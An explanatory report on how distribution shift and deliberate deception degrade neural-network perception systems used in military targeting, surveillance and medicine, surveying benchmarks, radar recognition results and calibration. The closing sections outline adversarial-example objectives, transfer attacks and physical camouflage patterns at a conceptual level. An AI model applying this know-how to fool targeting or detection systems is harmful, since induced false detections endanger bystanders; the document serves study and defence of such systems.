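# Distribution Shift and Deception in Perception Systems That Make High-Stakes Decisions

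## What does a perception system decide, and how can the world mislead it?

A machine perception system is software that takes data from a camera, radar or other sensor and identifies what is there, such as a pedestrian on a crossing, a shadow on a lung scan or a tank under trees. Most modern systems use neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled examples instead of writing recognition rules by hand. The world keeps changing after those examples are collected. Researchers call any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use *distribution shift*.

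Cummings (2026), writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the vast majority of AI in weapon systems is still rules-based, though significant efforts are under way to introduce neural networks that learn from data. Surveillance has adopted learned systems faster. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), defence forces increasingly rely on learned detectors aboard drones, vehicles and fixed sensors. These detectors are often the first stage of a chain that alerts a human operator or another program to people and equipment, so their mistakes affect every later stage.

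### From an image to a list of probabilities

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a list that its designers drew up in advance. *Object Recognition*, in Foundations of Computer Vision, an MIT textbook, treats it as a function that takes pixel values and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class, with the numbers adding up to 1. The network first computes a raw score for each class. The usual last step, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the classes are tank, truck and bus, and a picture's raw scores are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest, 84%, is the confidence score.

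The classifier divides the whole 100% among the classes on its list, so given a picture of a combine harvester, it would still divide 100% among tank, truck and bus. The softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so a high percentage for tank doesn't mean that the picture looks much like a tank. For example, subtracting 8 from every raw score gives −4, −6 and −7, but the percentages stay exactly the same.

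A detector also locates objects, returning boxes around parts of the image, each with its own class scores. Many detectors first propose candidate boxes, then run a classifier on the patch inside each and discard duplicates. They report a box only if its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real objects but also lets through more false detections. Detectors usually also have a "background" class for boxes that contain nothing of interest. This partly eases the closed-list problem, but the network learns what background looks like from the same training examples.

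Training sets the network's numbers. For each example, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.17 if the "tank" above really was a tank and about 3.2 if it was a bus. The program then makes many small adjustments to the network's numbers to bring the average penalty down. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes it from the average over everything the system will ever meet, which is the one the designer wants to be low. Training acts only on the empirical risk, so examples that nobody supplied have no influence on it.

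A network can do well for the wrong reasons. If every horse in the training images stands on grass under a blue sky, then grass and sky predict "horse" about as well as the animal does. Foundations of Computer Vision points out that a classifier that never has to locate the horse is not penalized for using this shortcut. Testing on held-out images from the same source will not expose the problem. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men, using sick samples from patients and healthy ones from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels and drinking habits, but those differences would mostly not have carried over to real patients.

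Military developers have less labelled data than most developers. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, notes that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarcer than labelled pictures of dogs.

### What the confidence score is worth

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) gives the standard example that answers with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. It measures departures from this by sorting answers into 15 groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, a quantity called expected calibration error.

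Hekler and colleagues tested three recent networks on ImageNet, a standard image collection with a thousand everyday classes. The networks were underconfident on familiar images, whereas earlier studies had found neural networks overconfident. One of the three, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its confidence scores were too low for how often it was right, which gave it a calibration error of 0.094. Dividing all the raw scores by one well-chosen constant cut the error to 0.016.

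On images with severe artificial corruption, the same repair raised the calibration error of EVA, another recent network, by up to 0.034. The ImageNet results also transferred poorly to four collections of medical images, where convolutional networks, an older family of designs, were consistently better calibrated. Underconfidence is probably the safer fault in a dangerous setting, as Hekler and colleagues suggest. But calibration is an average over a population of images, and a figure from one population is weak evidence about another. When an object's class is missing from the system's list, every answer is wrong, so the system is overconfident if it reports any confidence in its answer.

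### Four ways the data can shift

The images x that a system encounters and their correct labels y follow a joint distribution, p(x, y), which can be factored in two ways. The first is p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each image appears and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given that image. The second is p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is how common each class is and p(x|y) describes what members of that class look like. Types of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

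Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The images look different, but the correct labels are still among those the system can assign. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that starts working at night. The categories are still familiar, but performance can be expected to drop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists typical causes, including a camera that has begun to blur, fog thicker than the designers planned for, and a car built for American roads but driven in Britain.

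*Semantic shift* occurs when new data contains a class that was absent from training, such as when a system trained only on cars and pedestrians encounters a bicycle. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), p(y) = 0 in the training data for every class in the new data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) conclude in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the model should not make a prediction in this case. A plain softmax classifier cannot abstain, so it needs an extra rule that flags unfamiliar inputs or withholds doubtful answers.

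Under *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Each class looks as it did in training, but the classes appear in different proportions. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of tank and truck photographs, then used on a road with a thousand trucks for every tank. The same blurred shape that was equally likely to be a tank or a truck in training is now almost certainly a truck.

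*Concept shift* changes p(y|x) but not p(x), so the images stay the same while the correct answers change. A building that held a school last month and holds a command post this month may look identical from the air. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) states as a general result that no test using only unlabelled images can detect a shift in which only the meaning of the labels changes. Someone has to supply the new definition, and preferably some newly labelled examples. In the building's case, that information has to come from a source other than the image.

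Researchers use "semantic shift" in different ways. Hodge and colleagues classify both label shift and concept shift as "semantic", and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, observes that computer vision researchers often use "concept" and "semantic" interchangeably. The narrow sense, in which an input's class is missing from the system's list, is worth keeping because every available label is then wrong.

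### Where the shift comes from

The same type of shift can arise with or without somebody intending it, and this affects how far past performance is a guide.

Much distribution shift comes from ordinary changes in conditions, such as a new season, dust, a different region, or a worn lens. Nobody chose these conditions to defeat the system. If engineers can collect enough images taken in snow, they can estimate how well the system will perform in snow.

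An opponent can also change how its forces look or behave. In the autumn of 2023, observers saw Russian bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Moore, a US Central Command technology official, gave this as the classic unclassified example, because many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. DefenseScoop reported that another official, Foster, more carefully called this the "presumed" purpose, and that Moore said throwing tyres on an aircraft takes far less time than training a new model. Both sides can keep adapting. In Ukraine, according to the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, Russia muffled its drones after Ukraine began locating them by sound,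 and Ukraine then adjusted its detection software.

People also build objects to deceive perception systems. Some are plain decoys that would fool a person too. Others are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by optimisation, a search through many small changes for one that makes a model misclassify the input. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that a person would easily recognise. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90% confidence, and kept doing so as they turned it. An error rate measured on ordinary photographs is little help in predicting how a classifier will label such an object, because its makers designed it to be misclassified.

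Yang and colleagues class adversarial examples as covariate shift. This is correct as far as the probabilities go, because the turtle is still a turtle and only its surface has changed. But the term doesn't distinguish images that fool the system by chance from images someone chose in order to fool it.

### Hiding a target and inventing one

An adversary can deceive a perception system into either of two errors. *Evasion* keeps the system from recognising a real target, as when a patch on a soldier's uniform stops a detector from registering the soldier. *Inducement* makes the system mistake something else for a target. Kwik calls these false-negative and false-positive strategies.

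Inducement is the kind of deception that endangers bystanders. It makes the weapon fire at whatever carries the pattern, whereas successful evasion usually keeps the weapon from firing and mostly harms the side whose weapon failed to recognize the enemy. The deceiver need not want civilians to die. Kwik describes a force that only wants enemy weapons to waste ammunition and does not care whether they hit a bus or a tree. Kwik also argues that producing a specific false target is harder than producing an arbitrary one. If so, the form of inducement that the most opponents can carry out also gives them the least control over who gets hit.

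Some cases don't fit this division neatly. An opponent might cause a surveillance system to report dozens of civilians around a military asset, so that the attacker calls off the strike for fear of killing them. Here a false detection protects the asset, as evasion would.

### When an error is hard to take back

A classification is high-stakes when a wrong answer does severe, irreversible harm, and more so when the same error can recur many times before anyone notices. Filing a dog under "cats" in a phone album does no damage and takes a second to fix. A missed tumour is far more serious, but a second reader or a later scan may still catch it in time, whereas a missile strike on a misidentified bus cannot be undone.

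The risk of deploying many identical copies of a model is easy to underestimate, because they all share the same weaknesses. Kwik cites a US Defense Department comparison with monoculture in farming, where a single flaw can endanger a large part of the force. In a fictional case Kwik wrote for the Lieber Institute, an occupying army's sentry guns have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One market day, the enemy hands out turtle figurines with a pattern that the guns classify as a rifle, and the guns shoot dozens of people on their way home. Investigators need weeks to find out why. The guns' clean record was accurate, but it gave no evidence of how they would respond to the figurines. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

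Even without an opponent, a system with good test results can raise mostly false alarms when the class it is looking for is rare. The share of examined objects that belong to that class is called the *base rate*. Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are real targets, and the system has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of real targets) and a 1% false-positive rate (it flags 1% of other objects). It raises 95 true alarms and 99 false ones (1% of the 9,900 other objects), so slightly more than half of its alarms are wrong.

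| Conditions | Real targets in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in testing | 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Shift raises the false-positive rate to 5% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| As in testing, but targets are rarer | 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

The second row uses the generous assumption that the shift does not change sensitivity. The third row shows pure label shift. The system has the same error rates as in testing, but there is less to detect on a quieter stretch of front, so about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

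Overall accuracy reflects almost none of this. It falls only from 99% to 95% between the first row and the second, while the share of alarms that are right falls by two-thirds. A system that never raised an alarm would also score 99%. An operator would notice the number of alarms rising from 194 to 590. Someone who knew that the area held 100 targets would see at once that something had gone wrong, but in a war nobody knows that number, and a sudden tripling of alarms could also mean an enemy offensive.

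## How much accuracy do vision classifiers lose in unfamiliar conditions?

A modest rise in a system's error rate can make most of its alarms false, so it matters how much error rates rise outside test conditions. The measured losses vary widely. A good photograph classifier loses one or two percentage points of accuracy when the brightness changes, while a radar classifier can fall from 97% accuracy to 23% when the setting changes from open ground to streets and factory yards. Neither case involves deception, and in both the correct label is among those the classifier can choose.

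### New photographs, corrupted photographs and new hospitals

Until about 2019, researchers mostly tested image classifiers on pictures held back from the training collection. Newer benchmarks deliberately change the data. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes replicated test sets, corruption benchmarks and deployment datasets. ImageNet-V2 is a replicated test set of new photographs for ImageNet's thousand classes, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-C is a corruption benchmark that adds blur, noise and artificial weather to the original pictures. WILDS is a group of deployment datasets in which the source of the data changes, for example from one hospital or wildlife camera to another.

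*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a mid-sized version of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can classify images without further training by choosing the class whose written description best matches the image.

| Test set | What differs from ordinary ImageNet | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 66.7% |
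| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions (200 classes) | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier network got wrong (200 classes) | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-C | Blur, noise, weather and other corruption | 25.5% |

CLIP scores higher on paintings and toys than on ordinary photographs, but the comparison is unfair because the test with paintings and toys has only 200 classes, while the photograph test has a thousand. CLIP's six-point drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 is harder to dismiss, because ImageNet-V2 was designed to match the original test set.

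In the WILDS hospital test, a network classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether the centre contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun in which a network trained on patches from three hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals it had never seen. A coin flip would score 50%, so at the worse hospital the network lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a pathologist learns to ignore much of that variation.

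The WILDS wildlife test covers 182 species. Its cameras differ in angle, lighting, background and vegetation, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025). Researchers score it by macro-F1, which counts both missed animals and wrong identifications and weights rare and common species equally. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reports a score of 39.2 out of 100 on new cameras for a method that adapts a CLIP network to each camera from a few sample images, compared with 35.2 for ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the task). On the WILDS satellite test, which has 62 categories of land use, the same method classified 59.0% of images correctly overall and 46.5% in its worst region. Yang and Ofli, in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, point to a shortage of data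 from regions such as Africa and Oceania. An overall average can therefore hide much lower accuracy in the regions with the fewest examples.

### Blur, frost and photographs of photographs

Much milder changes also reduce accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Four were versions of CLIP and two of Meta's DINOv2. They applied nine edits to the images, including JPEG compression, brightness changes, frost and several kinds of blur, at strengths meant to match ordinary editing.

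The more accurate of the CLIP classifiers fell from 68.4% on clean ImageNet pictures to 59.0% under a blur like frosted glass, its worst result. Changing the contrast lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points. DINOv2, with a final layer trained for the task, started at 86.6% and never lost more than 4.4 points. Its advantage was smaller on Food101, a set of food pictures, where frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1.

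Liu, Jiang and colleagues also examined how the losses arise. A foundation model converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that a final step uses to classify the picture. An edit that doesn't change the picture's content should barely move its embedding. The researchers measured this movement as the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the embeddings of all the edited versions of a picture. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. Computing the radius requires no labels, so engineers who have fitted that line once can estimate the likely loss on new, unlabelled pictures.

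These losses are far smaller than CLIP's 41-point fall on ImageNet-C. The two tests used different versions of CLIP, but the difference in corruption severity probably explains most of the gap. A figure such as "accuracy falls by 10%" therefore means little without a description of how the testers altered the images.

Cameras add variation that software edits may not reproduce. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had printed or shown on a screen and then photographed again under a total of 216 conditions. In the harshest group of conditions, average accuracy was below 20%. To predict which rephotographed pictures would be misclassified, Wei and colleagues ranked the pictures by how little probability the classifier gave to the right answer under simulated corruption. In the mild conditions, the riskiest fifth contained 67% of the failures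 on screens and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked pictures by the classifier's confidence on the clean versions. Simulation can help engineers decide which pictures to test first, but testing only the riskiest fifth in these mild conditions would have missed a third of the failures on screens and more than half of those on prints.

### Effective robustness

A new model may do better in the snow simply because it does better everywhere. To separate the two effects, researchers plot many models on a graph, with accuracy on familiar data along one axis and accuracy on shifted data along the other. The points often fall close to a line. *Effective robustness* is a model's height above that line:

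effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts from the model's familiar-data score

Suppose that models scoring 80% on familiar images usually score 60% on shifted ones, and that models scoring 90% usually score 75%. A new model that scores 90% and 76% loses 14 points under shift, compared with 20 for the older 80% models. Nearly all of that improvement is expected from its higher accuracy on familiar images, so its effective robustness is only 1 point, the difference between its 76% and the usual 75%. A model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 10 points, although it is less accurate than the new model on both tests.

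A model with a low value can still be the better choice, as the 90% model above is for either set of images. The measure shows only whether a technique has reduced the dependence on familiar conditions or has just raised performance in general.

CLIP attracted attention because it was well above the line on some shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, but found that CLIP stayed near the line on the WILDS satellite images. The paper suggests that CLIP's training pictures from the web contained many more everyday objects than satellite views. If so, CLIP's apparent robustness came partly from training on images similar to those that were new to the other models.

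### Satellite images from other places, sensors and dates

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight foundation models built for satellite data on 11 tasks. Each task pairs a familiar dataset with an unfamiliar one, and the tasks cover five types of shift, including changes in source, period, location and sensor. The models did about 20% worse on the unfamiliar data, and the gap stayed about the same regardless of a model's size, architecture, pretraining or fine-tuning. General-purpose vision models were about as robust, and so were models trained only on the labelled examples for the task. When Doerksen and Kerner fine-tuned the whole network, no model ranked first for effective robustness on more than two of the five types of shift.

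The breadth of this test makes its main result persuasive, but it also makes the causes harder to identify. As *RSPDBench* (2026) points out, benchmarks of this kind usually change several factors at once. For example, a dataset from another continent may also come from a different season and camera.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) isolated the effects of cloud and sensor faults by simulating them on otherwise unchanged images. They tested 16 image encoders, the parts of networks that produce embeddings. On four classification datasets, encoders pretrained on satellite images were no more stable than those pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, though no classifier can recover a label from ground hidden by cloud.

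The encoders' rankings also changed, and by the third grade of severity, an encoder's rank on clean images gave little indication of its rank on degraded ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data. One likely explanation is that many of these encoders were nearly tied on clean images, and a trend that separates weak models from strong ones can't rank models that are nearly equal. Developers choosing among the leading models face the same problem, so a half-point lead on a clean benchmark may be almost useless for predicting which model will work best in bad weather.

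### Radar recognition and the two vehicle datasets

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from microwave echoes that a moving antenna collects. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for automatic target recognition, in which software detects and labels military objects. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic system as three stages: the first discards ground that clearly holds no target, the second removes false alarms, and the third labels what remains. Published accuracy scores usually measure only the third stage, tested on small image crops that already contain a vehicle.

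For more than 25 years, the main test of that stage has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. Each vehicle sits on grass in the centre of its image, and most of the public images come from the same location. In the standard test, a network learns from images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) of 17° and classifies images taken at 15°. Modern networks reach about 99% accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that over half of studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

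Liu, Li and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. The images cover four depression angles, two radar frequency bands and four polarisations (orientations of the transmitted and received waves). The dataset holds about 97,000 distinct images, each in two coordinate systems. The team compared ten classification methods by training them under one set of conditions and testing them under another.

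| What changed | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | One setting | The other three | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction of view | A 60° arc around the vehicle | The other 300° | 29.0% |

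A random guess among 40 classes would be right 2.5% of the time, so even the lowest of these scores reflects some recognition. Changes to the radar's settings lowered accuracy by roughly 7 to 12 points, while a new viewpoint or a new scene lowered it by more than 50. Four different methods produced the six best scores. SARATR-X, which scored highest under familiar conditions, reached only 19.5% in new scenes. For detectors, which also had to locate the vehicles, the best average precision (a score that combines missed objects with false detections) fell similarly, from 95.5 in familiar conditions to 37.2 in new scenes.

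The score in familiar conditions probably overstates the methods' accuracy too. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. A network can then do well on the test by remembering near-identical training images.

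### Recognising a vehicle that is not there

A network can take a shortcut by identifying a vehicle from the ground around it, much as it might identify a horse from the grass. Researchers have suspected that this happens with the MSTAR dataset since 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several recognition methods scored well by using ground clutter that the training and test images shared.

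To measure how well a modern network could identify vehicles from the ground alone, Shaya blanked out a square covering the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested ConvNeXt-Small on what remained. In MSTAR, the largest square left only a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge, but the network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, which has five scenes instead of one field, it scored 63.3%. Shaya also checked whether the square's position revealed the answer. A network given only that position scored 5.2%, so the ground must have supplied nearly all of the information.

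The opposite experiment, which blanked out everything outside the square, gave 98.5% accuracy on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR. So a network can score high using only the vehicle, but it can also score fairly high without it, and you can't tell from the published accuracy which evidence it used.

The difference becomes important when the scene changes. Shaya trained networks on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in the city, the factory and the woodland:

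| What the network could see | Held-out images from training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background improved the network's accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, which means the background, which had previously helped the network, was now causing errors.

The shortcut doesn't explain the whole collapse. A network that never saw the wider background still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% accuracy. Some of that drop may still come from the background, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle occupied only about 45 by 45 pixels, so around two-thirds of the square was ground. But a new scene also changes the image of the vehicle. Liu, Li and colleagues describe buildings whose radar shadows hide part of a vehicle and nearby trees whose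 echoes overlap with it. Removing shortcuts would help, but most of the loss would probably remain.

### Missing viewpoints and incomplete libraries

A radar image of a truck taken from 15° above the horizon looks very different from one taken from 60°, because the length of the shadow and the parts of the truck that reflect most strongly both change. To measure the effect, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Every network received the same number of images per class.

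Accuracy depended largely on the distance to the nearest training angle. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle, but accuracy averaged 57% at 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. Training at 15° and 30° lowered the score to 63.9%, because the 15° images displaced more useful ones. The result might be different with many more images at each angle, which Shaya did not test.

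Real target libraries contain images of most vehicles from most angles, with gaps for a few. Shaya simulated this by training networks on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and ten other types at 15° only. At 60°, these networks correctly identified 9.0% of vehicles from the ten types, compared with 22.4% of vehicles when the training set had no 60° images. The networks trained on the partial set assigned 89.5% of the ten types' images to one of the 30 types that had 60° examples.

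The networks probably learned another shortcut, treating the viewing angle as evidence of the vehicle's type, because every training image that looked like a 60° view showed one of those 30 types. An operator would have trouble noticing this, because the networks identified the 30 well-covered types correctly 68.6% of the time and would seem fairly competent at that angle. At a gap of 15°, accuracy on the missing types fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

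Shaya calls these mistakes confident, but the published figures count labels, not confidence scores. The practical proposal would work whether or not the mistakes are confident. A radar operator always knows the angle of the image, so software can compare it with the angles on file for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would catch missing viewpoints but not unfamiliar backgrounds.

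### From simulated radar to real radar

Real radar images of military vehicles are scarce, so developers would like to train classifiers on simulated ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested networks trained on simulated images that other researchers had matched closely to MSTAR's vehicles and sensor settings. The networks classified between 11% and 26% of the real images correctly, while guessing among the ten classes would get about 10% right.

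Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised accuracy to between 73% and 92%. The noisy images don't look to a person like either the simulations or the real images. Rainey and colleagues presume that the noise made the networks less sensitive to the background and to exact pixel values, the details that a simulator is most likely to get wrong.

This is one of the largest improvements in the radar literature, and it came from a simple change. But the team chose the amount of noise by checking performance on real images, so a developer without real images could not have tuned it this way. The 50 networks behind each range also shared a design and training data and differed only in their random starting numbers. Their results still spanned 19 points, so one network's good result under shift may not carry over to the next copy that the same engineers train.

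### Do larger models and broader training solve the problem?

Small networks and narrow data seem to explain some of these failures. In the study of common edits, vision transformers, a newer network design, kept their embeddings more stable than older convolutional networks of similar size. *REOBench* (2025) reports that image corruption causes performance drops of under 1% to over 20% in satellite models, and that models trained on both images and language hold up better. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) found in *MMEarth-Bench* that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labelled data are limited, as they usually are in military work.

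Larger size alone has not consistently made models more robust. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that larger DINOv2 models were more stable than smaller ones under common edits, while larger CLIP models were generally less stable. In EarthShift, size made no consistent difference.

Even after pretraining on about 180,000 radar images, SARATR-X scored below 20% in new scenes in two sets of results. In Shaya's experiments, it scored almost the same on complete images as ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on everyday photographs, but it relied more on the background. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points above ConvNeXt. In new scenes it scored 16.8%. Shaya suggests that pretraining on radar images may have taught the network to represent terrain especially well. The comparison covers only one radar foundation model and one way of fine-tuning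 it, and in the original ATRNet-STAR results, SARATR-X scored slightly higher than ConvNeXt in new scenes.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP scores poorly on the WILDS wildlife and satellite images but improves greatly with fine-tuning. Broad training on its own is thus least useful for subjects that are rare on the web. However, *WildIng* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning also makes CLIP generalise less well and become more prone to shortcuts.

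Another approach lets the model adjust itself to unlabelled images as they arrive. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 such methods on CLIP. The best on the four natural variants of ImageNet raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.0%, and the best on corrupted images raised it from 25.5% to 30.9%. Two methods reduced accuracy on corrupted images to below 5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on the type of shift, which an operator may not know in advance.

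In the newest and most severe of the large tests, image classifiers lost about 45% of their accuracy, and vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, lost about 23%. The test, described in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026), starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds plausible details, an image generator draws the scene, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. The program keeps the picture that is hardest for ResNet-50, an older network, then adds more details to its caption, for up to three rounds.

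Those figures don't predict error rates in the field, because the program searched for difficult pictures and the generator may have added flaws to them. The smaller loss for vision-language models is encouraging but hard to compare, because they did a different task on different pictures. The overlap in failures between classifiers does carry over. The program selected the classification images only for their effect on ResNet-50, yet eight stronger classifiers with varied designs and training also did badly on them. Adding a second, more modern network as a cross-check may provide less protection than its separate design suggests, since Sivakumar and colleagues found that both networks tend to fail on the same unusual scenes.

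## How do physical objects and patterns deceive a classifier?

An attacker can change a picture, or the object in it, in whatever way most increases a classifier's error. This is a more direct way to search for weaknesses than using a program to generate difficult scenes. Changes to an image file can work even when they are too small for a person to notice. Deceiving a classifier with a printed pattern on a real coat or car is harder, and many attacks that succeeded in the laboratory have failed against commercial systems whose inner workings the attacker could not study.

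### Many small changes that add up

Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty for wrong answers. To make an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to raise that penalty. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) describe this as a search within a small region around the original picture. In simplified notation, the objective is:

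maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the network and L is the penalty. The change δ has one entry for each colour value in the picture, and ε limits how much each value can change.

An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong answer will do, as is usually the case when the attacker wants to hide a tank. In a *targeted* attack, such as making a bus register as a tank, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and so lowers the penalty for that label instead.

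Small changes can be enough because a picture has so many values to change. Close to the original picture, each change shifts the network's result by roughly the size of the change times the network's sensitivity to that value, and the shifts add up. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

total shift ≈ ε × the sum of all the sensitivities, ignoring their signs

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose that moving any one of them by a single brightness step out of 255 changes the tank's lead over the truck by only 0.0001. Moving every value one step in whichever direction reduces the lead would then change it by about 15, far more than enough to reverse the tank's lead of 4 to 2 in the earlier example. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the lead by about 0.04. The sensitivity in this example is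 invented, and the approximation breaks down for larger changes, but the calculation shows why a network that classifies images with random noise correctly may still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

The attacker needs the network itself to calculate the sensitivities, which makes this a *white-box* attack. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't have the network, but may be able to send it many trial pictures and study the outputs. The attacker can also design the change on a different model and rely on *transfer*, the fact that a change that deceives one model often deceives others. An army will rarely let its enemy submit trial pictures, so transfer is probably more realistic in war.

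### From an image file to a real object

An attacker who edits a file has to deceive the model once, on a known picture, whereas a pattern on a coat has to work in every picture a camera takes of it. The wearer moves, the light changes, and the printed colours differ from those on the screen. The pattern can be plainly visible, but the area it covers, the colours a printer can produce and sometimes the need to look natural usually limit its design.

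The usual objective for such patterns is therefore an average, as Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-PGA*, a study of patterned cars. In the notation above:

maximise, over all patterns T, the average of L(f(I(T, c)), y) over conditions c

Each c is one combination of camera angle, distance and lighting, and I(T, c) is the resulting picture of the object with pattern T on it. Attackers usually calculate the average from simulated pictures. Lou and colleagues attribute many failures of physical patterns to this, because simulators simplify light and materials. They add that a good average can hide conditions in which the pattern fails. For example, a pattern that works from nine directions out of ten has a high average, but a drone circling overhead will soon view the object from the direction in which the pattern fails.

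### Patches and patterned clothing

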